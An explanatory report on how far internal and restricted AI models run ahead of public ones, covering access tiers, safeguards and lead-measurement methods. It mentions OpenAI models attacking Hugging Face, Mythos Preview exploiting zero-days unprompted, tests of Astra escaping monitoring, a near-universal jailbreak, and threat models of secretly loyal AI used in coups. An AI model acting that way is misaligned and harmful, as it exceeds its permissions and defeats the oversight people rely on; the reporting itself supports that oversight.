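# How far internal and government-only AI models run ahead of public ones, and what that lead is worth

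## Why the newest AI models are used in private first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and most people use them as chatbots or coding assistants. The public usually can't use the newest one. Its developer has trained it enough for staff to work with it, while customers still use its predecessor. Government testers and selected businesses may also get access during this period, and some models are never released to the public.

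AI companies were using their newest models in private before the current concern about the practice. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research. The stakes are higher now because the models do part of their developers' own research and engineering. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who think the power of AI is outpacing human control of it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people inside the two companies are now debating whether future frontier models should ever be released.

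### From pretraining to general release

A developer starts by pretraining a neural network, which means running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts text well. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example because the company described its development in some detail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the pretraining text came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and other models.

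A pretrained network can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful as an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Anthropic uses post-training to train Claude toward the values in its constitution, a published description of how Claude should behave.

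Training produces several versions of a model over time. Anthropic saves snapshots, copies of the model at successive points in training, and keeps variants alongside them, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Researchers run these copies to see how training is going and what the model could do if it never refused. They are the first people who can use the model, and the public will not get the "helpful only" version.

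Early results suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wider access, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's published evaluations come mostly from a final snapshot, so staff were already using the model while it was still being developed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how, by April, they were using it across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with a person closely involved and sometimes not.

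Anthropic gave only small groups of outsiders access to Mythos Preview. External testers, including government organisations, looked for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A small set of customers got access through a limited research programme, and Anthropic also offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. It decided against general release largely because the model had, on its own, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers during tests.

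OpenAI took the same approach further with GPT-6 Astra, having tightened its internal procedure after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, followed by a restricted first period before more staff can use it as a coding agent. OpenAI began giving customers access on 3 September 2026. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations came first. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* identifies the earliest of them as customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow.

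A model's release delay is the time between its first internal use and its general public release. Astra has a release delay. Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview generally, so it is a withheld model and has no release delay to calculate.

### Reasons to go first

Some of the delay is the time that testing takes, and internal use is itself a test. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers often learn what a model can do by using it, and learn of its faults only after something fails. Both companies' accounts partly support this. Anthropic reports that it found problems in its own safety processes after it began using Mythos Preview, and OpenAI writes that its internal use of Astra shaped the safeguards it launched for customers.

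Companies also have a financial reason to use their newest models privately first. Researchers are the scarcest labour at an AI company, and Stix and colleagues imagine a developer going from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions by running models in their place. Revenue from selling access might look small beside that. They also see a strategic reason, which is that in a market where the leader takes nearly everything, competitors can buy access to a model and use it to catch up. They therefore expected companies to hold back more of their best work, though they acknowledged in April 2025 that the public evidence was limited.

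Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Two days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that the jump in productivity had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post as a sign that leading laboratories live slightly in the future. Because Sottiaux was praising his company's product in its launch week, the post is weak evidence of the size of the effect. It is better evidence that people at OpenAI valued the period of private use, though the company still put the model on sale.

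Mythos Preview stayed internal for a different stated reason, the danger of its cyber capabilities. Outsiders can't easily separate the motives, because a company that withholds a dangerous model can still use it. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in the Axios report that Yeni Şafak relays, said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Patel (2026) argues against withholding models in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, and wants developers to make each model public for at least 90 days before it may help build a successor.

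### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Astra more or less fitted this definition before September 2026. Because of the word "exclusively", it no longer did once customers had it, even if OpenAI's engineers kept using it for the same tasks.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model by the work it does, whether or not the public can also use it. Such a model carries out privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluation, safety research, and maintaining the systems that support this work. A publicly available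 model may still write the code that trains its successor, and public access does not remove the risk that it inserts a flaw in that code.

Charnock and colleagues reserve the term "unreleased models" for models that no one, or almost no one, outside the developer can use. They see a distinct risk in these models because outsiders can hardly judge what the most advanced one can do, and so cannot judge what an adversary could do with a stolen copy.

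The definition by tasks is better for overseeing what AI does inside a laboratory, because it still covers a model after it goes on sale. A lead, however, depends on who else has the model. Even for measuring a lead, the strict wording of Stix and colleagues gives odd results. Under it, Mythos Preview would have stopped being internally deployed as soon as a few outside customers could log in, though almost everyone still lacked access. It is simpler to call any use of a model inside the company that built it internal deployment, whether or not outsiders can use it too, and to determine separately which outsiders have access.

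The boundary between internal and public deployment already affects when developers are expected to disclose risks. Anthropic's safety policy called for a published discussion of a new model's risks within 30 days of some internal deployments, and immediately upon a public one. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the limited research access programme might count as public deployment. On that reading, the discussion was due when the programme's first customers got access, but Anthropic did not publish it until 7 April.

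### A common scale for capability

To claim that an unreleased model is ahead, somebody has to compare it with a released one. Individual benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, serve badly for this over any length of time, because new models soon score close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them by mid-2026, into a single score for general capability. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The underlying statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

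$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available results. It reports each model's capability score with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

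Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are in arbitrary units, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The index can understate or miss a private lead. A specialised model can get a low score while being very capable in its own field, so a large advantage in hacking alone could look modest. A model also needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to receive a score, so it can't be scored if its developer publishes nothing and lets nobody else test it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its own internal version of the ECI.

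### Why a private lead matters politically

A company that uses its best model early gains something over its competitors, which is ordinary business. The political worry concerns much stronger systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, asks how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors:

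- Singular loyalties: leaders could replace soldiers and officials, whose cooperation they now have to win, with AI systems that obey one person or a small group.
- Secret loyalties: somebody could build AI systems that appear to serve the law or the public while they covertly serve him, and tests might well miss it.
- Exclusive access: a few people could possess capabilities in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence that those who might oppose them lack.

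All three dangers require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, able to surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to have put AI systems to work in important posts, whereas exclusive access could arise within one company while only its staff can use a model. Forethought argues that exclusive access would make the other dangers worse, for instance by helping a chief executive hide loyalties that outside auditors lack the skill to find.

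The release delay is easy to calculate from two dates, but it may be a poor measure of exclusive access. A company might keep a model to itself for six months while a rival laboratory has one just as good. The public is then behind, but the people best placed to resist the company are not. Another company might be ahead of everyone for only six weeks, but with a model that can break into most of the software its opponents depend on. The number of employees with access also matters, and it could be three or several thousand.

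## Who gets which version: access tiers from developer staff to the public

An access tier is a group of users who get the same version of a model at the same time and on the same terms. Developers stagger their launches, with staff getting a model first and the public some months later. The earlier tiers often also get a different version, with fewer refusals or more tools. The public may never get that version, so the earlier tiers can keep a lead even after the public release.

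### Staff and helpful-only models

The people who train a model have the widest access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares use inside AI companies with use by customers. A customer reaches the model through a fixed interface with limited permissions, and the developer meters and logs the use. An employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before any request), adjust the rules for its behaviour, or connect it to other AI systems. The internal copy may also have permissions that customers' copies lack, such as reading the company's private code and launching training runs. The comparison draws on public statements and earlier research, so it is better evidence of which kinds of access exist than of how many employees have each.

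Staff also use helpful-only models, which are versions without safeguards. These are more useful for some research, and they let staff measure dangerous abilities. A model that refuses questions about viruses gets a low score even if it could have answered them correctly. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly in one OpenAI test of the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. A version that never refused would probably have scored between the two. OpenAI used a helpful-only Astra for the most sensitive biology tests.

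Other employees mostly get the newest model as a coding and research assistant. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and tightened access to them. It also monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the task. As written, these rules also cover the training team.

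### Evaluators and governments

Outside evaluators get a model for a set purpose and usually for a short time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examined whether Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring. UK AISI had limited time and did not finish testing the model on tasks with many steps. It also saw only part of the model's reasoning, because the interface failed to return up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long simulated cyberattacks.

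Four private organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards could see more of how those safeguards worked, because OpenAI gave them a testing interface that reported which stage had blocked an attempt. In return, OpenAI asked for records of their attacks. Much of OpenAI's own testing drew on the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which no external interface offers. An outside evaluator may therefore have a model before the public does and still know much less about it than the developer.

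Some government agencies use the models as well as evaluate them. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government is among the testers with full access to Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that US officials also have a say in which companies join the developers' restricted programmes.

### Partners, customers and users of open weights

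A trusted-access programme gives selected outside organisations a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. Most of these programmes are for cybersecurity, because defenders have to do much of what an attacker would do to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. The developer vets applicants and keeps monitoring those it admits.

Ordinary business customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. They get the public version and pay by the token, a short piece of text. What the developer records depends on the product. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in ChatGPT, Codex and one of its APIs, though it has promised some customers to retain none of their data. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days without exemptions, including traffic that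 comes through other companies' platforms, and logs each time a person looks at it.

Consumers use the same public models through an app, with tighter limits on how much they can use them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, API customers had full access from the first day. Subscribers were to have it at no extra cost for about two weeks, then pay for usage credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Two people who pay for the same plan may also get different versions of a model. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it knows or predicts are under 18. For accounts it considers higher risk, it switches Astra to a setting that refuses most cybersecurity requests with both defensive and offensive uses.

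A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own hardware. Users of these open-weight models can remove the safeguards, and no developer sees what they do. They can't run Astra or Mythos 5 this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a complaint from security researchers that the limits on their vetted access put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. These attackers may get more done with a weaker model that never refuses than defenders can with a stronger one that sometimes does.

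Terms vary between companies and models, but in 2026 they looked roughly like this:

| Tier | Version and safeguards | Tools and limits | Who decides on admission | What the developer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Snapshots and variants, including helpful-only models | Private code, training runs, model settings | Developer | For Astra, all work with tools, including the chain of thought |
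| Other staff | Newest internal version, after alignment checks in Astra's case | Coding and research tools, for company work | Developer | As for the training team |
| Outside evaluators | Public or special test configuration | Set purpose, often a short period | Developer, by agreement | Often the full record of attacks on safeguards |
| Government agencies | Anything from a test configuration to full cyber capabilities | Depends on the agreement | Developer and government | Mostly unknown to outsiders |
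| Trusted-access partners | Public model with some safeguards lifted, or a specially trained model | Authorised defensive or research work | Developer, sometimes with government involvement | Use of the model; Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days |
| Business and API customers | Public version | Payment by the token | Mostly open to anyone who pays | Safety monitoring; retention varies |
| Consumers | Public version, stricter for minors and higher-risk accounts | Usage limits of the subscription | Mostly open to anyone who pays | Safety monitoring |
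| Users of open weights | A different, published model with removable safeguards | The user's own hardware | Nobody, after publication | Nothing |

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both products use the same underlying model, so the small group had no head start over the public, and its advantage came from the different safeguards on Mythos 5.

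Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic informs the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for the defenders who use Mythos 5. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a configuration applied when the model runs, separate from the weights. Anthropic can presumably move a customer from one tier to the other by changing a setting.

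The capability gap, meaning the difference in measured capability on the same date, depends almost entirely on the task. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and in those sessions Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform effectively alike. In Anthropic's cyberattack tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Averaged over all kinds of work, there would be almost no gap between the public and the partners, but on hacking alone the gap would be very large. Anthropic's tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, though. In a brief testing period, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. A member of the public with such a technique would have something much closer to Mythos 5.

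At launch, Anthropic's own staff had the least restricted version for biology. Fable 5 passed most of the public's biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to give some outside researchers access within weeks to a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. Its own protein designers had already used Mythos 5, which the company says sped up parts of drug design around tenfold and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Those figures come from the company that sells the model, but its paying customers could not have done this work with Fable 5 at the time.

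The biology version kept its cybersecurity safeguards, so a biologist and a network defender on these programmes would each have a capability the other lacked.

### GPT-6 Astra, from testers to subscribers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in more stages. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of "alpha testers", according to *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, two days before the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune that the group included people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The company declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot count the members of the most privileged external tier or judge their interests.

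The first customers came from Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. They got the model early, but their version was no less restricted than the one subscribers were about to get, since OpenAI's system card describes this stage as starting with full production cyber safeguards. Security was only part of the reason for the limited release. Astra is a very large model, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that limiting the release would let OpenAI add computing capacity.

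Paying customers came next. OpenAI promised access within days to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and to developers through its API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Some users were unhappy even with this short wait, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. A week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API.

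The public version will review code for security flaws and write patches. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it refuses more advanced work, such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that demonstrates that an attacker could use a particular flaw). OpenAI's system card gives results for the same underlying model under two settings. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 92% under the settings of Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted defenders. For red-teaming, in which security staff find weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

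Such differences make published scores harder to interpret. Before the launch, OpenAI released exploit-development results from Astra with Daybreak Blue access and noted that they did not reflect the default configuration. A subscriber who bought access because of those results got a model that would refuse most such tasks.

Subscribers also work under closer supervision than they did with earlier models. OpenAI's monitoring system can pause a task if Astra appears to be about to do something the user did not authorise. ChatGPT and Codex users can then review the action and continue, but API tasks stop. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

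### Glasswing, Daybreak and Google's restricted launches

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public in any form. Dataconomy (2026) put the membership at around 50 organisations at the end of April, and TechSpot put it at about 150 in June. Anthropic adds partners periodically, so the programme had probably grown, though the two outlets may have counted differently. TechSpot also reports that members had found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, which gave them a head start on repairs. Anthropic consults the US government when it expands the membership, and it planned a broader programme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to join.

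OpenAI's Daybreak is much larger. Individuals as well as organisations can apply, and OpenAI says it has "thousands" of participants, according to The Vanguard USA. The company checks identities, requires legal attestations, restricts members to approved uses and monitors what they do. Even in an approved organisation, a member who has not turned on OpenAI's stronger account security gets the standard version, so two colleagues in one security team can be in different tiers.

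In August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue gives defenders the general-purpose models without the outer systems that screen cybersecurity requests, but the models keep their trained refusals. Red gives defenders models trained further for cyber work. OpenAI compared the two on advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general model that summer, completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard in place and 2.0% through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%.

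These percentages measure a model's willingness to help more than its skill, and the restricted model was not consistently more skilled. On the ExploitGym test, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. It was worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter and less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit development, Sol with Blue access performed best under the standard step limit. Defenders in the more exclusive tier therefore had a more compliant model, but would have done better with the general one for some jobs.

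In November 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model. OpenAI claims, based on its own benchmarks, that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If those benchmarks are reliable, these customers now have a model that is more capable at cyber work as well as more compliant.

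Daybreak also reaches people who have no account with it. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that approved companies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, can build the cyber models into their own security products. Their customers benefit from a restricted model they cannot prompt directly, and they are not included in a count of Daybreak members.

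Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026, and to its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Business Today, Google is deploying gradually while it continues to evaluate the safeguards and collects feedback from its first users. Carbon is mainly for cybersecurity professionals and developers with demanding technical work. But Google has announced API prices, starting at $2 per million input tokens, so this looks more like the early stage of a commercial launch than a closed program like Glasswing. Google ran its advertised tests without guardrails, so Carbon's 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, may overstate what customers can do with it.

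### Access without full control

An employee may work all day with a model well ahead of the public version and have no permission to use it for private purposes. The advantage belongs mostly to the company, which decides what the model works on. Giving several thousand employees access does not necessarily distribute power widely, because a handful of executives could set all their tasks. The rule against private use also depends on enforcement. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra covers misbehaviour by the model, and the company has a separate insider-risk programme for misbehaviour by people.

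An evaluator who has a model for only a few days can't build it into daily work, so this access is a poor basis for a lasting lead. In cybersecurity, though, a few days may be enough to find valuable flaws. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular is disclosing the flaws responsibly, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept them secret and used them long after its access to Astra ended.

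Partners in Glasswing or Daybreak may have access to a model for months, but they can only send it requests and receive answers, not inspect it. The developer controls the weights and safeguards, monitors use and can end the service. TechCentral reports that Anthropic abruptly disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US export control order on 12 June 2026, so partners lost Mythos 5 at the same time as the public lost Fable 5. A company that wants to repair its own software can tolerate this dependence, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who might have to oppose the developer or its government, because either could cut off the model during a dispute.

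## How to define and measure a lead between two groups

To measure a lead, somebody has to choose two groups and a scale. The group that is ahead is the holder, which might be the staff of one laboratory. The reference group is whoever the holder is ahead of, such as the public, a rival laboratory or a rival state. On any date $t$, let $H(t)$ be the highest capability score among the models the holder has had so far, and $R(t)$ the highest score among the models open to the reference group. A lead can then mean any of these quantities:

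- The capability gap, $H(t)-R(t)$, is the difference in score on one date.
- The backward lag is how long ago the holder first had what the reference group has now. In symbols it is $t-\min\{s: H(s)\ge R(t)\}$, where "min" picks the earliest date that qualifies.
- The forward lag is how long the reference group will take to reach the holder's present level, or $\min\{u: R(u)\ge H(t)\}-t$.

On a chart of scores against time, the gap is a vertical distance between the two groups' curves, and both lags are horizontal distances.

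Enough time has passed since January 2025 to work out all three measures for that month. On 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best closed model on sale, meaning one that people can use only through a company's service, was OpenAI's o1, which scores 142.7. The capability gap between users of closed models and users of open weights was therefore 3.0 ECI points. The first closed model to score as high as R1 was o1 itself, released 34 days earlier, so the backward lag was 34 days. The forward lag, counted from 20 January, was 186 days, because no open model matched o1 until Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3 on 25 July.

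Published figures are nearly always backward lags. The forward lag matters more for exclusive access, since it is the time the holder will have the capability to itself. For today's best model, the forward lag is a forecast, and it depends on what rivals will do with their computing power and staff. Averaging past forward lags only partly solves this problem, because the average has to leave out every lead that is still running, and these may include the longest ones.

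### Hidden models and stepwise releases

Anyone can look up the release dates and scores of models on sale, but $H(t)$ is hidden for a laboratory's internal models. Outsiders rarely know when staff first got a model, and they can't run benchmarks on it. A developer may use several snapshots at once, so even its own staff would have to decide which one counts. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the true gap because leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

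Later evidence sometimes fills in part of the curve. Epoch AI's data gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it scored. OpenAI therefore already had some form of o3 when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If that form was as good as the released version, which scores 147.1, the gap between OpenAI's staff and users of open weights was then 7.3 points, more than twice the gap measured from the models on sale. Open models would have needed about a year to close it. The December version may have been weaker, since OpenAI had almost four more months to work on o3 before releasing it.

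Private use before release also makes the backward lag too short. If the holder used a model for a time $d_H$ before releasing it, a lag calculated from release dates is short by $d_H$. The correction is different when the reference group is a rival laboratory, because its staff also had their model before the public did, for a time $d_R$:

$$\text{lag between laboratories} = \text{lag between releases} + d_H - d_R.$$

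*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the American lead. That is a guess about $d_H-d_R$, and few of the dates needed to check it are public.

Even where both sides are visible, laboratories release models only every few weeks or months, so each curve is a staircase. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. By Epoch AI's scores, the lead of closed models over open ones changed overnight:

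| | 15 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| Best open model | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | Kimi K3, 157.3 |
| Capability gap | 10.5 points | 5.2 points |
| First closed model at the open model's level | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 |
| Backward lag | 7.9 months | 4.4 months |

Moonshot AI had presumably been getting closer for months, but all of that progress appeared in the scores on one day. Averaging the lead over many days is therefore much more informative than measuring it on a single day.

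The gap stays constant until somebody releases a better model. The backward lag grows by one day every day until the reference group gets something better, and then drops. When the holder gets a better model, the gap widens and the forward lag usually lengthens, but the backward lag doesn't change. If Anthropic had given its staff a model scoring 180 on 15 July, the backward lag that evening would still have been 7.9 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that this happened with Mythos Preview, which had no effect on its estimate of the backward lag because Kimi K3 was far behind it. Analysts quote the backward lag more often than the other measures, but it is of little use for detecting a secret advance.

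The steps also leave a choice of where to start counting. Kimi K3's score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from the model just above it gives a backward lag of 4.37 months, and counting from the one just below gives 5.29 months. Interpolating between the two gave 5.27 months with the preliminary score available in July, and would give about 4.9 with the higher score Epoch AI published later. Fitting a line through each country's record-setting models and measuring the distance between the lines gives 6.08 months. Fitted lines treat both sides alike and show whether the distance is growing, but they smooth away any sudden break from the trend, and Kimi K3 may have been one.

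### Open models against closed ones

Users of open weights and users of closed models are a convenient pair for testing these methods because the models' scores and release dates are public. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lead varied widely and sometimes vanished. Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, but open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

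Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 for the days from 1 January to 28 May. It found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11, and describes the distance as slightly larger than before. But the first estimate averages over capability levels across almost three years, while the second averages over days across five months, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind.

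The measured lead can depend more on the index than on the year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that gives heavy weight to tasks for AI agents and short coding problems. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses this index to calculate an open model's lag as $D-T$, where $D$ is the model's release date and $T$ is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high. The results range from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind on this index when it came out in June 2026, but the same formula gives 6.9 months with its ECI score.

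*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds a similar difference for Kimi K3, which was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Kimi K3 looked better still in Moonshot AI's own results, where it beat Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company chose to report. Of those benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

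Developers can train towards a benchmark whose questions are public, so it is useful to check the lead on private benchmarks too. One way to measure the lag on either kind is to pick a score, say 40%, and count the time from when a closed model first passes it to when an open model does. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so every score that o1-preview was the first closed model to pass, and R1 the first open one, gives a lag of 4.3 months, dated January 2025. Across about 110 such lags on 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

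The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. If so, the private figure is more accurate, and the lag in everyday work could be even longer. But some of the difference may come from the testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting services to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured service lowers the score. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath questions, which may have helped closed models pass certain scores early. Both problems would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long.

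Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparisons over several years should not measure all models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, uses today's hard tests, so all models from 2023 score near the bottom and their order is mostly noise. The ECI has less of this problem because it can compare models that took different tests, but it still needs enough overlap between old and new benchmarks to link them.

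### Turning points into months

A gap in points and a lag in months should be two descriptions of the same distance, and in a simple case they are. Suppose the holder's best score rises in a straight line at $v$ points a year. If the backward lag is $B$ years, the reference group now has the score the holder had $B$ years ago, and the holder has since gained $vB$ points. So

$$\text{gap}=v\times B \qquad\text{and}\qquad B=\frac{\text{gap}}{v}.$$

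The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or by 14 points a year since September 2024 on Epoch AI's later estimate. At 15 points a year, the 8-point gap of May 2026 corresponds to $8/15$ of a year, or 6.4 months. At 14 points a year, it corresponds to 6.9 months. Epoch AI's headline estimate was four months, based on the same data as the 8-point gap.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decided that an open model had caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the scores for each sample. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open model could therefore qualify even if the closed one was probably better.

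Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an earlier model than K3, shows how this shortens the lag. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a best estimate of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so on a strict comparison K2.6 was level only with the leader of early November, five months before. If K2.6 outscored Gemini 3 Pro in one sample out of ten, Epoch AI would count it as level with the frontier until 11 December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models overtook Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would fall to 4.3 months. Epoch AI makes no such allowance when it calculates the capability gap, which uses the best estimates alone.

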